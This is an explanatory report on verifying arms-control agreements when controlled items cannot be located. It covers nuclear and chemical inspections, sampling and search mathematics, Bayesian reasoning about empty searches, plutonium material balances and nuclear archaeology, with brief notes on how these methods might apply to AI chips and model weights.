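# Verifying arms-control agreements when the controlled items cannot be located

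## What inspectors must show, and why missing items make it hard

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an arms-control agreement. Over the past sixty years states have agreed to limit or give up long-range missiles, chemical weapons and the material for nuclear bombs, among other things, and many of these agreements include some means of verification. Two international bodies do much of the checking. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and Russia have mostly inspected each other. Researchers now ask whether the same methods could work for an agreement on artificial intelligence, which would control AI chips (processors built for training or running large AI models) and model weights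 (the file of learned numbers that makes a trained model work).

UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute and a London verification centre, lists three purposes of verification: to detect violations, to deter them, and to let honest parties show that they are honest. Detection can deter without being perfect, since a state considering cheating can never be sure how long it will get away with it. But a cheating state can exploit the third purpose by opening only the sites it chooses, passing every check there, and claiming a "clean bill of health". This causes much of the difficulty in verifying agreements when the controlled items cannot be located.

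### Declaration, inspection, judgement, response

The process usually starts with a declaration, a party's formal statement of what controlled items it has, how many, and where they are. Under a comprehensive IAEA agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, the state must submit its first report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). The agency uses that report to draw up an inventory, which it adjusts using later reports and inspections. An agreed starting inventory like this is called the baseline, and a mistake or lie in it carries forward into everything after it.

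Inspectors then visit sites to count containers, measure their contents, take samples and compare the results with the operator's books. States also watch from outside with their own satellites, radars and electronic listening systems, which treaties call national technical means. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, notes that the United States and Russia would run these systems with or without a treaty, whereas inspectors need a treaty to let them in.

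Woolf divides the task of judging the evidence into two jobs. Analysts use images, intercepts and inspection reports to work out what the other side has, though parts of the picture will be unclear. Political leaders then decide whether that picture fits the treaty text, which may itself be vague, and whether an ambiguous activity matters enough to act on. Better satellites improve the analysts' picture, but leaders still have to make that decision. If they conclude that something is wrong, they can raise it with the other party, which may explain itself or correct the problem before any penalties are imposed.

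No verifier promises to catch every violation. As Woolf describes it, the United States considers a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it is confident that it can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. The IAEA aims for credible rather than absolute assurance. Small violations can go undetected under either standard, and the speed of a violation matters as well as its size. The IAEA estimates that a state with all the necessary facilities ready could turn plutonium metal into finished bomb components in 7 to 10 days, while low-enriched uranium would take 3 to 12 months. Yearly inspections are therefore too infrequent for both materials, especially plutonium metal.

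### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if the declared items are as the party described them, and complete if it includes everything the party should have declared. An item or site that the agreement covers but the party has not reported is undeclared.

Suppose a country declares ten bombs in a bunker, and inspectors with perfect instruments confirm that all ten are genuine. The declaration is correct about those ten, but inspecting the bunker would not reveal an eleventh bomb hidden in a barn 300 kilometres away.

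The inspectors have learned nothing about the barn. Suppose that before the visit a neighbouring government put the chance of a hidden bomb at one in five. The inspectors would find ten out of ten whether or not there was a hidden bomb, so their result gives the government no reason to change that estimate. More precise instruments would not help, because the inspectors took no measurements in the barn.

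Finding all ten declared bombs in the bunker is weak evidence that a government has no eleventh. Passing this check would suggest honesty only if cheats were more likely than honest states to fail it. Careless cheats might be, but a careful cheat has every reason to keep its declared bombs in perfect order, and careful cheats are the greater concern.

The list of ten is still useful. *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a 2005 analysis from the US National Academies, the country's scientific advisory body, notes that once a state has agreed to declare everything, a single weapon missing from the list is a violation unless the state can promptly explain it. Without the list, discovering a hidden weapon would not by itself show a violation. Someone still has to find the weapon, however. The National Academies judge that inspectors can verify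 declared stocks at declared sites with high confidence, but that the main problem with hidden stocks is knowing where to look.

South Africa's case shows that inspectors can confirm declared items more easily than they can rule out undeclared ones. The country built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s, began to dismantle them in 1990, and announced all this in 1993. According to the National Academies, inspectors easily confirmed that the highly enriched uranium it had declared was in storage. It was much harder to establish whether there had ever been more. With the government's full cooperation, the IAEA used the original records to recalculate the enrichment plant's daily output over its lifetime, and interviewed people who had worked there. The total agreed with the declaration to within 25 kilograms, about 5 per cent of the declared stock. The IAEA then concluded that it had no evidence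 that the declaration was incomplete. This was the strongest conclusion available, though weaker than finding that the declaration was complete. Verification goes worse when governments cooperate less. For example, the OPCW found gaps in the list of chemical weapons that Syria declared in 2013.

### Quantities, odds and seals

Inspectors need to know how large a violation they are looking for. The IAEA's unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the making of a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with at least 20 per cent of that isotope. Only the uranium-235 counts, so 100 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent holds 60 kilograms of uranium-235, or 2.4 significant quantities. The figures allow for losses in manufacture, but the National Academies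 judge that states with nuclear weapons could make more than one bomb from each significant quantity.

Detection probability is the chance that inspectors find a violation of a given size if it exists. Take a store with 100 drums, each of which should hold 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235. To steal one significant quantity, a thief has to empty ten. How many drums must the inspectors open to have a 90 per cent chance of hitting at least one of those ten? The IAEA uses the approximation

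n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of drums, D is the number that the thief must empty, and β is the chance of missing them all that the inspectors are willing to accept. With N = 100, D = 10 and β = 0.1, the formula gives 20.6, so they open 21. A fifth of the work buys a nine-in-ten chance, assuming that their instruments never mistake an empty drum for a full one. That is a good bargain.

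But N is only the number of drums on the operator's list. An unlisted drum in another building cannot be sampled, so the probability of detecting it is zero even if the inspectors open all hundred listed drums.

A false alarm is a finding of violation against a party that complied. Accounts at plants that handle powders, liquids and gases never balance exactly, because every measurement has some error, so a compliant plant will sometimes appear to be short of material. Inspectors must choose how large a shortfall will start an investigation. The IAEA generally sets the probability of a false alarm at a small value such as 1 per cent, which should still produce about one false alarm per round of tests at a hundred compliant plants. With a lower threshold, inspectors would detect smaller thefts but accuse more honest operators. Reducing both false alarms and missed thefts requires better measurements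 or more of them.

Inspectors can't measure everything afresh on each visit, so they try to keep continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing where an item is and that nobody has altered it. They put a seal on the container and a camera in the room. When they return, they examine the seal, the way it is attached, and the container itself, since a thief could cut through the back without touching the seal. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, but it does mean the inspectors have to measure the contents again, which they can do only if they know where the contents are.

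### Four kinds of ignorance

People speak of "missing" items in situations that have little in common, and a method that works in one may be useless in another.

Inspectors sometimes know how much material there is but no longer know where it is. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors still could not locate it in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Such an estimate becomes more outdated each month it goes unchecked, but inspectors can still use it to judge when they have found all the material.

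South Africa presented the opposite problem. Inspectors knew where the enrichment plant was, but not how much enriched uranium it had produced. Search teams and satellites are of little help with that question, so inspectors have to rely on ledgers, electricity bills and the chemistry of the waste.

Inspectors may also know neither where the material is nor how much of it exists. Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the IAEA knows neither its exact location nor whether it contains any nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). The agency at least knows to ask about this plant, which it could not do for a plant that nobody had declared or noticed. If inspectors find 50 kilograms without knowing how much exists, they can't tell whether they have found all of it or a tenth.

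The parties may also agree to keep the locations of some items secret. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited mobile long-range missiles without requiring either side to reveal where each launcher was at all times, because an enemy that could find a missile could destroy it. Inspectors therefore need a way to count such items without locating them.

### What the item itself allows

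How far inspectors can close any of these gaps depends mostly on how big the item is, what detectable signature it has (heat, radiation, chemical traces, or a shape that a satellite can recognise), how hard it is to make, and whether its owner can copy it.

| Item | Size | Signature | Making it | Copying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Kilograms per bomb | Weak radiation, easy to shield | Hard; needs reactors or enrichment plants | Impossible |
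| Nuclear warheads | Fit in a van | Weak radiation; guarded bunkers stand out | Feasible in many large buildings, given the material | Impossible |
| Long-range missiles | Many metres long | Visible outdoors; flight tests are conspicuous | Hard; needs specialised factories | Impossible |
| Chemical agent | Drums to tonnes | Chemical traces at close range | Within reach of many chemical industries | Impossible, though a new batch needs only the recipe and ingredients |
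| AI chips | Fit in the hand | None in storage; power use and heat when thousands run together | Very hard; few factories can do it | Impossible without such a factory |
| Model weights | A file on a drive | None | Costly the first time; needs many AI chips | Trivial |

Warheads and their nuclear material are easy to hide. The National Academies estimate that detectors can pick up their radiation from roughly 100 metres away or less, even without shielding. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons, and commercial vans could move them without an escort. Satellites can easily spot a purpose-built weapons bunker but would probably miss weapons stored in a warehouse on an industrial estate.

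Production is easier to see, though how much easier depends on the material. A reactor that makes ten significant quantities of plutonium a year has to shed about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and infrared sensors on satellites can detect that. A centrifuge plant that makes ten significant quantities of highly enriched uranium a year would need about 10,000 square metres of floor and about 300 kilowatts of power. Many ordinary commercial buildings are that size and use that much power, so watching for production sites works less well for uranium than for plutonium.

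AI chips look like a favourable case by this measure. Stored chips give off nothing that inspectors could detect, but very few factories can make advanced ones, and running a large number together takes a lot of electricity. Like bombs, chips also cannot copy themselves, so if inspectors know how many the factories have made, they know the maximum number anyone can be hiding.

Training an AI model takes a great many chips, which someone may notice, but it does not limit how many copies of the model's weights can exist. The owner can copy the file for almost nothing, then show inspectors the intact original while keeping the copy hidden on another drive.

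## What a search that finds nothing proves

Inspectors can find a bomb hidden in a barn only by searching barns, and there are usually more barns than they can visit. If they search some and find nothing, the value of that result depends on how likely they were to find a hidden bomb if one existed, and on whether the barn containing it was among those they could have chosen to search.

### Sampling a list of sites

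Say that inspectors have a list of 120 candidate sites where a state could be hiding prohibited items. Three of the sites are guilty, meaning that they really do hold some. The inspectors have time for 30 visits and draw the 30 sites at random. With N sites, r of them guilty, and n visits,

detection probability = 1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites out of N. The fraction is the share of possible draws that miss every guilty site, and it is easiest to calculate one site at a time. The first guilty site escapes if it falls among the 90 that the inspectors skip, a chance of 90/120. If it does, the second escapes with a chance of 89/119, and then the third with 88/118. Multiplied together these come to 0.42, so the inspectors have a 58 per cent chance of visiting at least one guilty site. For a 90 per cent chance they need 64 visits, which is more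 than half the list.

The result is very sensitive to the number of guilty sites:

| Guilty sites out of 120 | Detection probability with 30 visits | Visits needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 108 |
| 3 | 58% | 64 |
| 10 | 95% | 24 |

A state that keeps everything in one building is less likely to be discovered than one that uses ten, but it would lose the whole stock if inspectors found that building.

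The calculation so far assumes that inspectors who visit a guilty site always find the hidden items. In practice, they may walk past a false wall. The IAEA separates the chance of selecting a falsified item from the chance of recognising it as false, and detection requires both selection and recognition. If inspectors at a guilty site find the items only 70 per cent of the time, the chance of detection after 30 visits is about 44 per cent instead of 58.

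A shortcut for this calculation is 1 − (1 − κf)^r, where f is the share of sites visited, κ the chance that a visit to a violating site detects the violation, and r the number of violating sites. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) applies it to a search for nuclear warheads hidden among the 7,852 satellites of the Starlink network. Inspecting spacecraft would fire photons at each satellite they checked and look for the neutrons a warhead would emit. If they checked a random tenth of the satellites and recognised a warhead 90 per cent of the time, they would have a 37 per cent chance of catching a state that had deployed five. Huber thinks this may be enough to deter violations.

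### From a goal quantity to a sample size

In a real inspection, nobody knows r. At declared stores, the IAEA instead calculates how many items a thief would have to falsify to obtain a chosen goal quantity, usually one significant quantity. It divides the goal quantity by the average amount in each item and rounds up. The result is D in the rule used earlier for the store of 100 drums, n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D)), where β is the accepted chance of a miss.

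Each falsified item has a chance of about 1 − n/N of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all D are left out is about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the rule. For the 120 sites with three in violation, the rule gives 64.3, which rounds up to 65, one more than the exact answer.

The number of drums a thief must empty to get the goal quantity, D, depends on how much material the operator packs into each one, so packing also affects how many drums the inspectors must open. With 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235 in each drum, they must open 21 for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that has been emptied. With 1 kilogram per drum, the thief must empty 25 and the inspectors need to open only nine. With 10 kilograms per drum, the thief needs to empty only three and the inspectors must open 54.

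Higher detection probabilities require opening many more drums. In the store of 2.5-kilogram drums, opening seven gives a 50 per cent chance of detection, opening 21 gives 90 per cent, and opening 37 gives 99 per cent. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the IAEA has chosen to accept 90 to 95 per cent for the most sensitive nuclear material.

A thief could also take 250 grams from every drum. Any drum the inspectors opened would then be short, but a quick radiation check would probably miss a 10 per cent shortfall. The IAEA therefore makes rough measurements of many containers to catch large thefts from a few, and precise measurements of a smaller random sample to catch small thefts from many.

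The rule treats all the drums as equally full. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989), written at the IAEA, points out that this is generally untrue to some extent. If ten of the hundred drums held 5 kilograms each, a thief who knew which ones could take a significant quantity by emptying just five of them, and opening 21 drums would catch the theft only 70 per cent of the time. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* (Krieger and Burr) explains that the IAEA's measure is the chance of finding a falsified item when there are at least enough of them to yield a significant quantity. The chance is lower for smaller thefts. A thief who emptied five ordinary drums, taking half a significant quantity, would also be caught only 70 per cent of the time.

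### Searching an area

Sometimes inspectors have no list, only a region. The mathematics for this comes from the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group, which had to find hostile submarines in the Second World War. One of its members, the mathematician Bernard Koopman, worked out the chance that a searcher moving at random over an area finds an object that stays put:

detection probability = 1 − e^(−vWt/A)

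Here v is the searcher's speed, W the width of the strip in which its sensors work, t the time spent and A the area of the region. The quantity vWt is the total area swept, counting ground again each time it is covered. An aircraft that flies at 200 kilometres an hour and can spot the object within a strip 1 kilometre wide would take 50 hours to sweep an area equal to a region of 10,000 square kilometres. If it flew perfectly spaced parallel tracks, it would cover the whole region and be certain to find the object. Random tracks overlap and leave gaps, so the chance of finding the object is 63 per cent after 50 hours, 86 per cent after 100 and 95 per cent after 150.

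Real searches usually fall between the two, and the random law is a sensible default when the searcher isn't sure how evenly the tracks covered the area.

Searchers can do better than even coverage if they know something about where the object is likely to be. Suppose a region has two equal districts, with an 80 per cent chance that the object is in the north and a 20 per cent chance that it is in the south. The searchers have time to sweep an area equal to the two districts combined. Under the exponential law, splitting the time equally gives a 63 per cent chance of detection, and spending it all in the north gives 69 per cent. The best plan is to search the north until the chance that the object is there and still undetected has fallen to 20 per cent, the same as in the south, and then divide the remaining time equally. This gives a 71 per cent chance of detection, which even coverage would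 need about a fifth more flying to match.

All of this depends on the 80 per cent being right. If the object is actually in the south, the best plan finds it only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for even coverage. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) examines the gap between the chance of detection a searcher calculates and the real chance, and proves that the real chance approaches certainty as search time grows without limit. Inspectors rarely have that long, and no amount of time helps if their map assigns zero probability to the true location.

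### Updating a suspicion

After a search finds nothing, governments mostly want to know how likely it is that the state is hiding something. Detection probability describes a search before it happens, so it does not give that likelihood.

Bayes' rule gives the answer. Say that a government puts the chance of a hidden stock at 30 per cent, and that the search had an 80 per cent chance of finding the stock if it existed. Imagine a hundred such cases. Thirty states have a stock, and inspectors find 24 of these, missing six. They also find nothing in the other 70 states, which have nothing to find. Of the 76 states where the search came up empty, six have a hidden stock, so the suspicion falls from 30 per cent to about 8. In symbols, with a prior suspicion p and a detection probability q,

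remaining suspicion = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Two governments can read the same report of a search that found nothing and reasonably disagree about whether the inspected state is hiding anything. A friendly government that put the probability at 5 per cent before the search would lower it to 1 per cent. A hostile one that started at 70 per cent would lower it to 32 per cent, and would probably want another search. Inspectors can defend a figure for q, the probability that the search would find a hidden item, because they base it on the number of visits and the quality of the instruments. They have no comparable basis for p, the starting probability, which depends on a government's wider view of the state.

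The satellite search illustrates the difference between the chance of catching a violator and the assurance gained from finding nothing. A state with five warheads in orbit would face a 37 per cent risk of discovery. But if the search finds nothing, Huber calculates only 43 per cent assurance that no more than five are in orbit. Assuming beforehand that every possible number of warheads is equally likely gives the same figure. That is an odd assumption about a real state, since it makes a thousand hidden warheads as likely as none. A government that considered large numbers less likely than small ones would be more confident after the same search.

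### When the list may be incomplete

The 80 per cent above assumed that the stock, if it existed, was somewhere the inspectors might look. Suppose instead that the inspectors have a list of candidate sites with a coverage of only 50 per cent, meaning a 50 per cent chance that the hiding place is on the list. If it is, they have an 80 per cent chance of finding the stock, so their overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent. The table shows how this lower chance affects a suspicion that began at 30 per cent.

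| Coverage of the list | Overall detection probability | Suspicion left after an empty search | Suspicion left if the search of the list was perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 8% | 0% |
| 90% | 72% | 11% | 4% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 18% |
| 20% | 16% | 26% | 26% |

The probability of detection cannot exceed the share of possible locations on the inspectors' list. If half are missing, that probability is at most 50 per cent, even if the inspectors take apart every building listed. Better instruments and more visits would reduce the remaining suspicion only from 20 per cent to 18, which is hardly worth paying for.

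On the same numbers, if a stock exists and the search with 50 per cent coverage has missed it, the odds are five to one that it is at a site not on the list. The inspectors should therefore spend the next month looking for new candidate sites.

Coverage is much harder to estimate than the other quantities, because visits to listed sites give almost no information about it. When the state supplies the list, as Syria did in 2013, coverage depends on the state's honesty. When inspectors draw up the list, they can test it against sites discovered independently. If a defector names ten real sites and six were already on the list, coverage may be around 60 per cent. That estimate is probably too high, since sites that are easy for a defector to learn about may also be easy for analysts to spot.

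Leaving coverage out of the calculation means assuming it is 100 per cent. Even if inspectors visited all 120 sites and found nothing, the result may be very weak evidence of compliance.

### When failures come together

Repeating a search helps only if the second search could fail for different reasons than the first. Suppose inspectors think there is a 30 per cent chance that a hidden stock exists, and a search would have an 80 per cent chance of finding it. One empty search lowers their suspicion to 8 per cent, and a second, equally good and independent of the first, lowers it to below 2 per cent. But if lead shielding hid the stock from the first team, a second team with the same detectors will miss it too, and the suspicion should stay close to 8 per cent.

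Shared failures also weaken a single large search. In the earlier example, three of the 120 sites are in violation, and a visit to one of them detects the violation 70 per cent of the time. If the inspectors visit all 120 and each visit succeeds or fails independently, they have a 97 per cent chance of detecting at least one violation. If instead there is a 30 per cent chance that the state has found a way to defeat their method everywhere, their chance is only 70 per cent. The IAEA makes the same distinction for measurements, where repetition averages out random errors but does not reduce systematic ones.

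The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, is a well-documented case. Each of the plane's two flight recorders had a beacon that should have sent sound pulses underwater for about 40 days. Two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. Sonar searches of other areas that August and in the spring of 2010 also found nothing, and French investigators then asked a team of search analysts to work out where the wreck was likely to be.

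Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they interpreted the ships' failure to hear either of the aircraft's two beacons. They estimated that each beacon had an 80 per cent chance of surviving the crash, and that the ships had a 90 per cent chance of hearing a working one within range. If the beacons survived or broke independently, the ships had a 92 per cent chance of hearing at least one. If anything that broke one would break both, the chance was 72 per cent. The analysts gave more weight to the second possibility and settled on 77 per cent. They therefore reduced the probability that the wreckage lay where the ships had listened, but not to zero.

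A new search found the wreck of Air France Flight 447 in April 2011, after one week, in an area that ships had already covered. One recovered beacon gave no signal even with a fully charged battery, and Stone and colleagues conclude that both beacons had probably failed. Welsh (2014) remarks in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that searchers who had ruled out that area would never have found the wreck.

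The analysts were even more cautious about the first six days, when aircraft had seen no floating debris. Their calculations implied that this was unlikely, so they assumed a 70 per cent chance that the aircraft search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. They called this figure subjective, and it was a guess. Inspectors could usefully estimate the chance of an unknown flaw in their own searches, because leaving it out amounts to guessing that the chance is zero, which is a worse guess.

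### An opponent who picks the place

Unlike the wreck, a state that hides weapons is trying to avoid inspectors, and it will use what it knows about their habits.

Suppose that 30 of the 120 sites look suspicious because they have guards and their own power supply. If inspectors always use their 30 visits on those sites, they will catch anything there, but the state can safely use any of the other 90. If they choose at random from the whole list, every site has a 25 per cent chance of a visit, and the state cannot improve its odds by studying the inspectors. They could also mix the two methods, making 20 visits to the suspicious sites and 10 to the rest, which would give a suspicious site a 67 per cent chance of a visit and an ordinary one 11 per cent.

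The best inspection plan depends on how freely the state can choose a hiding place. If it could hide a stock anywhere, it would pick an ordinary site, so giving every site an equal chance of a visit is safest. If the stock needs guards and power, it makes sense to favor sites that have them, provided that every site keeps some chance of a visit. Mathematicians have studied such contests as inspection games since the 1960s. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) notes that in the stable outcome, both sides typically choose at random, with carefully set odds.

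Inspectors can undermine a random draw by leaving out the items that are hardest to reach. In Huber's satellite study, a fleet of 69 inspecting spacecraft could visit every Starlink satellite within five years, but 11 of those spacecraft, 16 per cent of the fleet, are needed to reach just 67 satellites, 0.8 per cent of the targets. If inspectors left those satellites out, a state that knew this would have 67 safe places for a warhead. Huber proposes checking them some other way, for instance on the ground.

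### Items that move between visits

The sampling formulas assume that nothing moves while inspectors work through the list. If a stock can move, it may end up at a site they have already visited. If a single truckload moved to a new site, picked at random, after each visit, inspectors who visited all 120 sites in turn would have a 63 per cent chance of finding it, compared with 100 per cent if it stayed put. A state with advance warning of each visit could evade detection far more reliably by keeping the truck elsewhere.

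A state can also hide a shortage at declared sites by moving items between them, which the IAEA calls borrowing. A state that has taken ten drums from one store replaces them with ten from another before the inspectors arrive, then returns the borrowed drums before they inspect the second store. The inspectors count the same ten drums twice, and both stores appear full.

One remedy for borrowing between stores is to inspect both at the same time, or so close together that no truck could make the journey in between. This takes more inspectors, and it works only if they cover every store that could lend material. Another remedy is to make visits random and at short notice. At some fuel fabrication plants, the operator submits its data in near real time, before it knows whether an inspection is coming, and inspectors can then check the plant against that data. Ordinary notice is often too long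 to stop borrowing. For routine inspections under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice for plutonium and for uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week for other material, although it may make some visits unannounced.

A freeze on movement gives a small team the benefit of simultaneous inspection. The state agrees that nothing will enter or leave the listed sites for a set period, and the inspectors visit them one after another. They can then add up their counts as if they had made them all at once. Huber suggests a version for satellites. An inspecting spacecraft may need many days to reach its target, so the treaty would require the chosen satellite to hold its orbit until the inspection is over. The IAEA can freeze nuclear material by sealing it until someone has time to measure it.

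If the state learns of the freeze a day before it begins, it can spend that day rearranging its drums, so the freeze has to start when the inspectors announce it or earlier. The inspectors also need seals, cameras or people at the exits to check that the freeze holds. These cover only the sites where they are placed, so a state could still drive a truck between two sites the inspectors have never heard of.

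## Estimating hidden stocks from production records

Inspectors can estimate how much of a controlled item a state should have without knowing where it is kept. Plutonium, for example, is made in reactors, which are hard to hide. If inspectors can establish how much plutonium a state made, they can subtract what it used or discarded and compare the result with what the state shows them. This comparison is called a material balance, and any shortfall is either an error or a hidden stock. UN inspectors drew up similar balances for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, and an agreement on AI chips could use the same method, starting with factory output.

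### From reactor heat to a stock of plutonium

Inspectors can estimate how much plutonium a reactor has made from the heat it has produced. Uranium atoms that split in a reactor release heat and neutrons, and some of the neutrons turn uranium-238 into plutonium. According to *Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter, 1993), a reactor designed to make plutonium yields about one gram per megawatt-day (one megawatt of heat sustained for a day). A state that ran one such reactor at 200 megawatts for 250 days a year over 20 years would have generated a million megawatt-days of heat and about 1,000 kilograms of plutonium.

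All of this plutonium starts out inside spent fuel. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium, but some leaves with the waste or stays in the pipes. The state may then use some in bomb tests. Radioactive decay removes a little more, which this example ignores. Inspectors have to estimate each amount, and each estimate has an error, given here as one standard deviation:

| Step | Amount | Uncertainty |
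|---|---|---|
| Made in the reactor | 1,000 kg | ± 30 kg |
| Lost to waste | 20 kg | ± 10 kg |
| Used in tests | 50 kg | ± 5 kg |
| Left in store | 930 kg | ± 9 kg when weighed |

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(30² + 10² + 5² + 9²), or about 33 kilograms. So if the inspectors weighed the store and found 900 kilograms, the shortfall of 30 kilograms would be within the uncertainty, even though it is nearly four significant quantities. If the errors were all in the same direction, they would add up to 54 kilograms.

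Most of the uncertainty comes from the reactor. Weighing the store perfectly would reduce the total uncertainty only from 33 to 32 kilograms, so inspectors would do better to spend their time on the reactor's history.

The same percentage error matters far more in a bigger programme. An error of 1 per cent in 100 tonnes is 1,000 kilograms, or 125 significant quantities.

### The American account

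The United States has drawn up this balance for its own plutonium. The Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons plants, published an account in 1996 that went back to 1944, and revised it in *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012). The figures are in tonnes:

| | Up to 1994 | Up to 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Made in production reactors | 103.4 | 103.4 |
| Acquired from other sources | 8.0 | 8.3 |
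| Used in war and in tests | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Discarded as waste | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Lost to decay and nuclear reactions | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Transferred to industry and abroad | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Stock expected from the books* | 102.3 | 97.8 |
| Stock held | 99.5 | 95.4 |
| Inventory difference | 2.8 | 2.4 |

*Includes 0.1 tonnes for classified transactions and rounding.

The inventory difference is the gap between the amount of material recorded and the amount found in a physical count. One country that checked its own plants, with full access to its own records, had an inventory difference of 2.4 tonnes, equal to 300 significant quantities.

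Measurement error could explain the difference of 300 bombs' worth of plutonium without any theft. *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the department's 1996 account, traces 68 per cent of the difference to the years before the late 1960s, when instruments and reactor calculations were less accurate. The sites that handled the most plutonium also had the largest differences, which fits measurement error better than theft. The department concedes that theft could explain a small difference, and says it has investigated every one.

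Workers emptying and closing old buildings have since recovered 0.3 tonnes of the missing plutonium at Rocky Flats, a bomb-component factory in Colorado, and 0.1 tonnes at Hanford, a reactor site in Washington State. More is probably buried in Idaho, where Rocky Flats sent waste between 1954 and 1970. Rocky Flats recorded 332 kilograms of plutonium in that waste, but a later study by Rocky Flats and the Idaho site raised the figure to 1,101 kilograms. The 2012 account does not yet subtract the extra 769 kilograms from the inventory difference. Doing so would reduce the difference to about 1.6 tonnes.

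Errors in the early reactor calculations could mean that some of the missing plutonium never existed, or that more is missing than the books suggest. Westinghouse Hanford Company's *Plutonium and tritium produced in the Hanford Site production reactors* describes headquarters records that raised an earlier total for Hanford by about 1.5 tonnes. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* argues from the amount found in waste that the United States made 0.4 to 3 tonnes more than it had reported.

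Notes to the 1996 account show that the Department of Energy adjusted some past production figures to match the plutonium it measured at the separation plants. If someone had diverted plutonium before that measurement, the adjustment could have removed it from the records as well.

Foreign inspectors would start from a worse position than a government reviewing its own records. Even Britain, the only nuclear-armed state besides the United States to have published an account of its fissile material production, found that officials had destroyed many early records and that some surviving figures had no units.

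### Physical evidence

A state that wants to hide plutonium can also falsify its books. Fetter thinks people who knew a plant intimately could invent a consistent operating history for it, though not easily. Forensic tests on paper and ink can expose a forged ledger, but a forger can change a computer file without leaving a trace. Fetter therefore proposed checking the books against physical evidence in the plants, an approach he called nuclear archaeology.

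In a reactor, some neutrons miss the fuel and strike the graphite blocks around it, where they turn trace impurities into isotopes that barely exist in nature. Operators replace the fuel many times but leave the graphite in place, so the amount of each new isotope depends on all the neutrons that have passed through since the reactor started. While only a small part of the impurity has changed,

share of the impurity converted ≈ σ × Φ

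where σ is the cross-section, the effective target area that each atom presents to a neutron, and Φ is the fluence, the total number of neutrons that have crossed each square centimetre. Calcium-40 has a cross-section of 0.41 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. Forty years of running at half capacity would give a graphite reactor a fluence of roughly 10²², enough to turn about one calcium-40 atom in 240 into calcium-41. After a single production cycle the figure would be nearer one in 24,000. Inspectors would take samples at several dozen points and use a computer model of the core to convert the fluence into plutonium.

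Fetter estimated the overall accuracy at about 10 per cent, limited mainly by the model and the operating records. A later version compares stable isotopes of impurities such as titanium, so inspectors need not know how much of the impurity was originally present. The National Academies cite reported errors as low as 2 per cent, assuming physicists first measure the relevant cross-sections more accurately. Even a 2 per cent error on the roughly 67 tonnes made at Hanford is 1.3 tonnes, or about 170 significant quantities.

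Governments have tried the graphite method on a few reactors, always with the owner's help, so it is untested on an uncooperative state. Göttsche (2024), in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, lists a 1994 American measurement of samples from a British reactor and a 2022 exercise by the two countries at a shut-down reactor. Measurements of the core also cannot easily distinguish the production of plutonium from that of tritium, a gas that boosts the yield of bombs, because the same neutrons can make either. This problem arises mainly in reactors that use heavy water.

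The depleted uranium that an enrichment plant discards, called tails, can indicate what the plant was making. Enrichment concentrates uranium-235, but the tails still contain traces of a lighter isotope, uranium-234. Making bomb material takes more stages than making reactor fuel, and the extra stages leave slightly less uranium-234 in the tails. For tails with 0.2 per cent uranium-235, Fetter calculates 7.19 parts per million of uranium-234 if the plant was making fuel enriched to 3 per cent, and 6.41 if it was making bomb material enriched to 90 per cent.

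That 11 per cent difference would be easy to measure, but the uranium-234 content of natural ore can itself vary by more than 10 per cent. Inspectors therefore need to know where the uranium came from, or to sample the ore or the enriched product. They can also date tails from the decay products that build up in them, so a state that removed the tails produced by a secret campaign might leave a suspicious gap in the dates.

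Tails are more useful for detecting large frauds than small ones. Making one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium leaves about 5 tonnes of tails, which would fit in a single large storage cylinder. To hide a tenth of American production, someone would have to remove 100,000 tonnes of tails.

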